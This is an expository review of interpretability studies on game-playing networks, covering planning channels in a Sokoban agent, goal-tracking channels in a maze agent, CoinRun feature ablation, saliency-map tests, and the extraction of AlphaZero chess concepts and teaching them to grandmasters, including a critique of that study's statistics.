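The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network computes $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ by applying 3×3 filters to the current board, the previous layer's output and the layer's own last output. $f$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, $i \odot j$ is what the layer adds, and $o$ controls what it passes on. The three layers run three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence, and the memory carries over to the next move.

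The DRC behaves as if it plans. It solves 4.7 per cent more levels when researchers show it the first position ten times before it has to act. But a network that relied on learned rules of thumb might also do better with extra time, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside the network.

They defined two concepts for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels are exact, but the team could assign them only after a level had ended, because they depend on the agent's later moves.

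A linear probe that read just the 32 memory values at a square predicted both concepts far better than probes on the raw board did. Adding the values from the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores its plan for a square at that square. The decoded directions, when drawn on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps, these routes became more accurate, with probe scores rising over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

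### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long way to do the same thing. Without intervention, the agent takes the short way. The researchers then steered it by adding the probe's direction vectors to its memory at chosen squares.

They wrote "never" onto squares of the short route at every step, and the appropriate direction onto the first square of the long route until the agent had acted on it. The network had to work out the rest of the detour. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random directions of similar size for comparison:

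| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well in the edits to the agent's route, apparently because some of them disturbed the short route enough to send the agent the other way. Their results varied, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points. The box edits in the third layer are the clearest evidence, since random directions almost never produced the right detour there.

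Bush and colleagues say a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The edits are strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the decoded route runs into an obstacle and then changes, or in which two boxes swap targets. These examples show that the decoded route improves over time, but not what causes the improvement.

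### Channels that hold a plan and kernels that extend it

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for that process in the weights of another DRC network, trained for two billion steps. They didn't need probes, because many single channels already correspond to a direction of movement. If a box will move down twice and then right twice, a "box down" channel is active on the two squares from which it moves down, and a "box right" channel is active on the two from which it moves right.

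The same group had earlier trained sparse autoencoders on this network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel, and the features for actions matched their labels slightly less well than the channels did, with F1 scores 5.9 per cent lower on average. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders because individual units are polysemantic, but this was much less of an obstacle in this network.

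The team inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by hand:

| Group | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future movement of boxes | 20 |
| Future movement of the agent | 10 |
| Movement in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The 59 channels in the top three rows are the path channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover the moves after that. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, because it can store the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

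Taufeeque and colleagues tested the grouping by erasing the values that a set of channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

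They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, over 10,000 moves:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels (two sets of four) | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

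The scores near 100 per cent are weak evidence of planning, because those channels sit just before the output and editing them almost amounts to choosing the move. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the team didn't exclude moves that push one. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes do worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The difference is large for the agent's movement, but for boxes it is less than four points, about the size of the margins of error.

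Identifying the path channels let researchers read part of the planning procedure from the filters that connect them. Suppose a box stands on the first square of a row and the target is the seventh. In a simplified version, filters that detect boxes and targets first activate the "box right" channel on squares 1 and 6. Other filters, called plan extension kernels, then copy each activation to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. After one round the plan covers squares 1, 2, 5 and 6, and after two it covers all six squares before the target. Kernels for turns pass an activation from one direction's channel to another's, but they are weaker, so a path continues straight until something blocks it.

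Walls produce negative activations, which stop a path from growing through the wall. The same kernels carry these activations back along the path and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. To test this, the team took moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation and made that activation positive. This prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. Short-term channels for different directions also suppress one another on the same square, so only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good paths, removing the connections between "down" and "right" left both paths active.

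The agent normally takes the shorter path, which makes sense because it loses 0.1 points with each step. The procedure explains this preference. The path channels don't measure length, but a short path usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. When the researchers started the network with a 13-step path and a 7-step path that each lacked two squares, it chose the longer one.

A 3×3 filter reaches only one square further each time it is applied, so a network without memory has to fit the whole process into the layers of a single pass. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban networks with and without recurrence that use about the same amount of computation. The recurrent networks performed best with two to four layers. The others improved with depth and, with a large budget, were still improving at 16 layers. Both results would be expected if the DRC extends its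 plans over time.

### How complete the Sokoban account is

This explanation covers how the plan arises as well as where it is stored, which few explanations of a game network do. Taufeeque and colleagues used it to explain and partly repair a known failure. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, including the outer walls, and failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15×15 because activations faded along a long path. When they multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network could solve such levels up to 25×25. For a 40×40 level, the paper's main text gives the factor needed as 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.

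The team also found path channels, extension kernels and mutual suppression in four more networks it trained from different random starting points. It had to label those channels automatically, using a method that scored an F1 of 73.7 per cent against the hand-made labels for the original network.

The researchers still call their account partial. They have no label for 21 channels, and can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to a level can change its plan. The labels are also approximate. A linear combination of the board's contents and the agent's later moves had a correlation of 66.4 per cent with the activity of box-movement channels, and 50.8 per cent with that of agent-movement channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because a linear combination can't capture plans that the network considers and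 rejects. A stricter test would be to write the described procedure as a program and measure how often it chooses the same route as the network.

The findings may also depend on the architecture. The DRC's filters suit a game in which everything moves one square at a time. Bush and colleagues do report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but nobody has described those networks' weights in similar detail.

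### Channels that track a goal in a maze

Finding a piece of cheese in a maze requires simpler concepts than playing Sokoban. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

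The researchers examined 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, about halfway through the network and found 11 whose activity tracked the cheese's location. To test this interpretation, they replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

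One number was enough to redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. They measured this by the average probability of each correct step on the way to a target:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the right move at step $t$ of an $n$-step path. Over all squares of 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. These numbers are not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at each of ten steps, the agent would walk straight to the target only 1.3 per cent of the time, and with 0.695 it would do so 2.6 per cent of the time. The measure also gives the agent credit for targets it would have approached anyway.

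The edit often failed for targets far from the route to the top right corner, and the agent often ignores real cheese in those places too. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so the network must have other ways to detect it. Channel 55 matches the cheese's location well, but the network also keeps that information elsewhere, so removing the channel would not necessarily make the agent lose the concept.

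The experiments by Mini and colleagues support the label "location of the cheese", which is narrower than their own description of the channels as representations of a goal. In another test, they subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and the agent became much less likely to go for it. Adding the difference a second time did not make the agent much more likely to go for it. In many mazes, the subtraction was equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network, which would stop the agent from walking to it whatever its goals were.

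### Blinding an agent to hazards in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020) trained a network on randomly generated levels until it failed only about one in 200. They calculated how much each activation in the third of its five convolutional layers contributed to the value output, and used matrix factorisation to group these contributions into a few features. Some clearly responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

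To blind the agent to a feature with direction $\mathbf{v}$, they changed the next layer's weights so that it first multiplies the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2},$$

which removes everything along $\mathbf{v}$ and leaves the rest alone. The directions were close to single channels, so this was nearly the same as disconnecting one channel. They tested each version on 10,000 levels:

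| Cause of failure | Original network | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit caused the predicted kind of failure and very little else. Ordinary damage to the network would be unlikely to be so selective. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise in the third row. But the edits did not blind the network completely. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them. Repeating the edit with further features achieved at most about half of that effect before it harmed other abilities. As in the maze, the network had more than one way to detect the object.

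### Do varied levels produce interpretable features?

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in the layer that detects objects, whose arrangement CoinRun randomises. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network's features for some aspect of a game, such as its objects, are usually interpretable if and only if that aspect varies enough in training. A network trained on few levels can memorise them, for instance by using the background to estimate how far away the end of the level is, but a network trained on many levels has to recognise objects such as buzzsaws wherever they appear.

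They tested this by training two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged whether each network's features were interpretable. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
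| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements of interpretability were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Both researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped scoring once they thought the trend was obvious. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

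No later study seems to have repeated the experiment, so the evidence since 2020 is indirect. The Sokoban network trained on 900,000 levels and the maze network on 100,000, and both have channels that people can label. This agrees with the hypothesis, but neither study compared its network with one trained on levels with little variety. Othello-GPT offers a closer comparison, because its board is easier to decode after training on random games than on human ones. But the random data set was also far larger, so variety may not be the cause.

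The maze networks would allow a better test. Their developers trained 15 networks that differed only in the size of the region where the cheese could appear, from a single square to 15×15 squares. If the hypothesis is right, channels that track the cheese should be clearer in the networks trained with larger regions. Mini and colleagues compared how these networks behaved, but looked for such channels mainly in the one with the 5×5 region.

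### Saliency maps and counterfactual tests

Looking for features and editing them takes a lot of work. A saliency map, which takes less, is a heat map of the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output when a program blurs, masks or recolours them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed the literature and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on such maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with a further experiment.

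In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the maps should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by editing the game state to move the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle left along with the bricks, but the original saliency pattern did not return.

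The saliency map therefore responded to something about that part of the screen as well as to the tunnel. This is good evidence against a general tunnel detector, but weaker evidence about aiming, because the test measured changes in saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent could also have learned to use tunnels only in some places, much as the Go network Leela Zero has a channel for ladders that run in one direction.

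In another Atari game, Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's character. Changing the score to false values made the agent play worse, so the saliency map had identified a real influence. But different changes hurt the agent's play by different amounts, while the score's saliency stayed about the same. A region's saliency is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent's play depends on it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game.

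### Spatial concepts and exact labels

Most concepts in these studies belong to a place on the screen or board, and a program can label them without any judgement. Fewer of the chess and Go concepts are like that:

| Concept | Tied to a location | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Next push of a box from a square (Sokoban) | yes | Exact, from the agent's later moves |
| Location of the cheese (maze) | yes | Exact, from the game state |
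| Buzzsaw (CoinRun) | yes | Exact in the game; people named the feature from examples |
| Aiming at a tunnel (Breakout) | partly | No agreed definition |
| Target square of the third move (chess) | yes | Exact, from the puzzle's solution |
| King safety (chess) | partly | Stockfish's formula |
| *Sente* (Go) | no | Reviewers' comments |

Concepts about location are much easier to find in a network and test. A convolutional channel is a map, so a researcher can compare it directly with the board. The result of an edit is also easy to predict and check, because the agent should walk to the marked square. It is harder to say which move a chess network should play if an edit makes it overestimate its king's safety. The high success rates in Sokoban and the maze are therefore no reason to expect a single channel to represent a strategic idea.

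Exact labels can mislead when they come from the agent's behaviour, because they record what it did and not what it planned earlier. Suppose the DRC first plans to push a box left, finds the way blocked and pushes it up instead. The label for that square is "up" from the start, so a channel that correctly showed the first plan would count as wrong.

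## Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Probes like those of McGrath and colleagues require someone to choose and label a concept first, which nobody can do exactly for a concept that no human has. Sparse dictionaries can find unnamed features, but a person still has to work out what they mean. In a study released in 2023 and published in revised form in 2025, Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players without naming them.

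"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" (Schut et al., 2023) uses move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 as its main example of superhuman knowledge. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. The paper defines superhuman knowledge to include both ideas that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with ideas they do have. The second criterion is much easier to meet, and the examples in the paper are closer to it.

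### From search lines to vectors

AlphaZero's tree search takes the place of human labels. In each position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If some idea explains the choice, the network's activations should show more of it along the chosen line than along a rejected one. Schut and colleagues therefore look for the sparsest vector $\mathbf{v}$ that scores at least as high at every step of the chosen line:

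$$\min \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ holds a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^{-}$ holds those for a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. $T$ is the length of the chosen line, and $\tilde{T}$ is the last move at which a rejected line may branch off. The researchers call the result a dynamic concept because it concerns a sequence of positions, whereas the bishop pair is visible in a single position.

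When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero's search did not rate either line as clearly better.

An invented layer with three units shows what the optimisation does:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 0) |
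| 2 | (5, 1, 4) | (3, 3, 1) | (2, −2, 3) |

Suppose the chosen line must lead by at least 1 at each step. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives it 2 against 1 at the first step and 2.5 against 1.5 at the second, and every other vector that works has a larger L1 norm. Unit 3 separates the lines only at the second step, so it gets no weight. The published formula doesn't include a required lead, and without one the zero vector satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm.

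Schut and colleagues searched for vectors in layer 19, the last block of the main network, and layer 23, in the policy head. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a single position supplies far fewer constraints, so some vector will nearly always fit, whether or not AlphaZero's reason for its choice applies to other positions. The researchers acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known concepts or fit only one position.

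To favour advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other. They also tested the optimisation on concepts that already have labels, including particular pieces, openings and Stockfish's concepts. It needed few examples, and it worked better for pieces than for Stockfish's concepts. In the 2023 version of their paper, they also used steering, a stricter check.

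### Teaching a student network

New concepts have no labels to check against, so the researchers tested whether each one could help another network learn. They looked for more positions where the concept's vector scored higher along AlphaZero's chosen line than along a rejected one. They called these positions prototypes and randomly split each concept's prototypes into a training set and a test set.

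The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that knew how to play chess but not, as far as they could tell, the concept. They chose the latest checkpoint whose preferred move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They then trained it to imitate the teacher's policy $\pi_t$ on the training prototypes by minimising

$$\sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x),\, \pi_s(x)\big),$$

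where $\pi_s$ is the student's policy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The test was how often student and teacher then agreed on the best move in the unseen prototypes. This stage, including the requirement for a suitable student, removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

The successful concepts were quick to teach. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student agreed with the teacher as often as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play did. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the concept's test positions, so the gain did not come simply from copying a stronger player.

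Students trained on prototypes also did better than the comparison students on random positions. If the prototypes taught only one concept, they should have helped mainly on positions involving that concept. Part of the benefit may come from the prototypes being good training material in general, perhaps because AlphaZero's plan is unusually clear in them. Training a student on the prototypes of a different concept would have been a more demanding comparison.

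### What counts as new

To decide whether a concept was new to people, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They fed 17,184 positions from each source to AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary:

| Where measured | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
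| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

They then tested each vector. They used singular value decomposition to find a set of basis vectors for each group of games, and measured how well the first $k$ of them could reproduce the concept:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Big\|^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\|\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Big\|^2.$$

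The vectors $\mathbf{u}_i^{h}$ come from human games and $\mathbf{u}_i^{a}$ from AlphaZero's. A positive score means AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept with less error than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass this one.

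The ranks show that AlphaZero's games produce activations in at least 412 directions of layer 19 that are missing from the sample of human games, but not that those directions contain ideas. A unit that responds to an odd, strategically unimportant arrangement of pieces in a long endgame would also add one to the rank. Schut and colleagues argue that a greater variety of positions can't explain the difference, because the input ranks are almost equal. This is only a partial answer, since the same pieces can appear on the same squares in both groups but in different combinations, and later layers respond to combinations.

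Both measures also describe the positions that people reach rather than what they know. A grandmaster may understand a long-term queen sacrifice and still avoid it because it is hard to play with little time left. The vector test is biased towards AlphaZero because the researchers fitted the vectors to lines from its games. Running known human concepts through the filter would show how often it wrongly classifies them as new.

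### A pawn move that makes a queen sacrifice work

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to play the bishop to e3 on move 9, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The only difference from the position the grandmaster would have reached is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

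Provoking a pawn move like this is a familiar idea, but the continuation is unfamiliar. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, opening a bishop's path to the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. After Black's bishop takes the queen and White recaptures, White has given up the queen for a bishop, a knight and a pawn, a loss of about two points by the usual count. White has no immediate win and goes on developing. White stands better because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, and would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

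In a second puzzle for the same concept, White plays a quiet queen move to d2 to prepare a later sacrifice of the b-pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's pieces and restrict the opponent's plans. They also linked it to known concepts in a graph, where its neighbours include space and recaptures.

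Readers had the same difficulty. In the discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess website Lichess, several asked what the concept was, and one doubted that something nobody can put into words is a concept. It can be one under Schut and colleagues' definition, which requires a concept to be transferable but doesn't require anyone to be able to describe it. The case for calling it a concept therefore depends mostly on the experiment with people.

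### Four grandmasters, three phases

The four participants had all held world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004 per cent of rated players. In the Lichess article, jk_182 identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's style, having studied its play closely for McGrath and colleagues' paper. The published scores are anonymous.

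Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, different from those of the others, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. They solved a first set of puzzles and explained their thinking.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without any description of the concepts.
3. They solved a new set of puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers never indicated which puzzles belonged together. They assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The 2025 version gives the number of puzzles solved, from which the percentages and totals below follow:

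| Grandmaster | First phase | Last phase | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The later version gives it as 7 of 15 but still lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 16 puzzles better. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before. Nearly half of the total gain comes from the first player, who started from zero.

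Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But that standard error is too small for their own counts. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11. They would vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one and two lost one, and even then the standard error would be about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 times its standard error, not seven times as the reported figures imply. This calculation also treats the concepts as independent, although each player contributed three or four.

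The result for any single concept is very weak evidence of learning. On the concept with the queen sacrifice, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, which Schut and colleagues take as a sign that people can learn the concept. But a player who learned nothing and had a steady one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would solve none of the first four and at least two of the next four about 8 per cent of the time. Across 13 concepts, luck alone would produce about one such result.

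### Learning the concept or learning the test

Even if the overall improvement is real, the players may have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player could conclude that the obvious attacking or developing move is usually wrong in these puzzles and look for a quiet alternative. In another of the study's positions, for example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue the attack on Black's king, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board.

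Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming. They reply that players this strong routinely look for unusual ideas, and so are probably less susceptible to priming than weaker players. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the second phase also showed the players what kind of answer counts as correct, and their playing experience would not have given them that information.

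The experiment can't separate learning a specific concept from priming, because no group of grandmasters studied unrelated puzzles. The student networks did have a comparison of this kind. Adding one for the grandmasters wouldn't have required more players, since each could have solved puzzles for four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions for only two, and then taken a final test on all four. Priming should raise the scores on all four concepts, while learning a specific concept should raise them mainly on the two the player had studied. Asking the players to sort unseen puzzles by concept would also have tested whether they recognised what the puzzles had in common.

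The final puzzles may also have been easier. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one easy puzzle can account for the whole gain. Schut and colleagues say that variable difficulty and overthinking may also have affected the scores.

Scoring grandmasters by their agreement with AlphaZero makes sense if the aim is for them to learn its ideas, but agreeing with AlphaZero doesn't necessarily mean playing better chess. In the 2023 version, one grandmaster calls AlphaZero's pawn move to g4 "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero is far stronger and more likely to be right, but the researchers had deliberately looked for positions where two strong versions of it disagreed. Checking the answers with a different engine would have shown how much worse the grandmasters' original choices were, and whether their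 final choices were better.

jk_182 raises a separate objection about the low scores in the first phase, arguing that people often know an idea and notice it in a position but miss a critical move later in the line. The bishop move to g5 fits this well. A grandmaster certainly knows that it provokes the pawn, but has to foresee the queen sacrifice four moves later to understand why the pawn matters. On this view, AlphaZero calculates better than the grandmasters, and the concept itself may not be new. This would explain the early failures, but it explains the later improvement less well, since looking at a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a world champion calculate much better.

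The players' comments offer some independent support for novelty. The grandmasters described ideas as "something new" and "not natural", and said that some were hard to spot even after seeing the solutions. Because they know chess theory extremely well, their remarks are more persuasive evidence than the ranks. But the remarks concern particular moves and plans, and in the published comments no player identifies an idea common to several puzzles.

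### An experiment with a comparison group

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn a machine's strategy in a much simpler task. Their 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network of nodes, where each link between nodes won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points. People tend to avoid such losses, but a learning program found the strategy within minutes.

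The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines. Each player in later generations could choose someone from the previous generation to learn from. They chose based on average scores, without knowing who was a machine. Every network was different, so copying a particular solution did not help.

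Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, at least one person used it in every later generation, when the machines were no longer present. Between 30 and 50 per cent of people in the later generations of the mixed populations also described the strategy in writing.

The comparison group rules out practice as the explanation for the difference between the two kinds of population. The study also measured success by points earned, not by agreement with the machine. The result shows that people can adopt a strategy they would rarely find themselves, but it doesn't fill the gap in the chess study. Anyone can state this strategy in a sentence and see its advantage in the score, but can't do either with AlphaZero's concepts.

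### Later claims and follow-up work

Schut and colleagues call their human study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed for statistical conclusions. Other papers describe the result with fewer reservations. Lin and colleagues cite it as evidence of machine-specific concepts that people can learn. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write that the grandmasters learned the concepts, which were therefore "alien, but learnable". Kim is also an author of the chess study.

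Hewitt and colleagues use the result to argue that people need new words for machine concepts. Familiar words encourage researchers to see human ideas in a network, and a new word would remind them that the match may be poor. They also want such words to be useful in many situations and precise enough to be informative. The concept behind the queen sacrifice doesn't yet meet that standard, because knowing a name for it would not tell a player when to apply it.

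The closest follow-up is the sparse autoencoder that Poupart trained on Leela to extend the idea of dynamic concepts. One set of features was supposed to contain only what a good and a poor line shared, and another set their differences. The first set could tell the two lines apart almost as well as the second, with an F1 of 0.54 against 0.57, so the autoencoder only weakly separated what the lines shared from how they differed. Poupart looked for features that work across many positions, while Schut and colleagues fitted a great many vectors and discarded nearly all of them, so this is not a failed replication. But it suggests that general directions for a good plan are hard to find. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* also fitted sparse vectors by contrasting positions, but only for themes that experts had already labelled.

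Go players have learned from a superhuman program without anyone extracting vectors from it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, in which human play improved after AlphaGo as players moved away from traditional strategies. Chess players could also learn from AlphaZero's games alone. Extracting vectors is worth the effort only if players learn more from puzzles chosen with them than from other good puzzles from the same games, and the grandmaster experiment did not include that comparison.

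Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with grandmasters or extended the full procedure to another game. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outside researchers can't recompute the vectors or the filters, and the players' individual answers are private. But Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles, so another team without access to AlphaZero could give them to new players and add a control group that studies unrelated positions.
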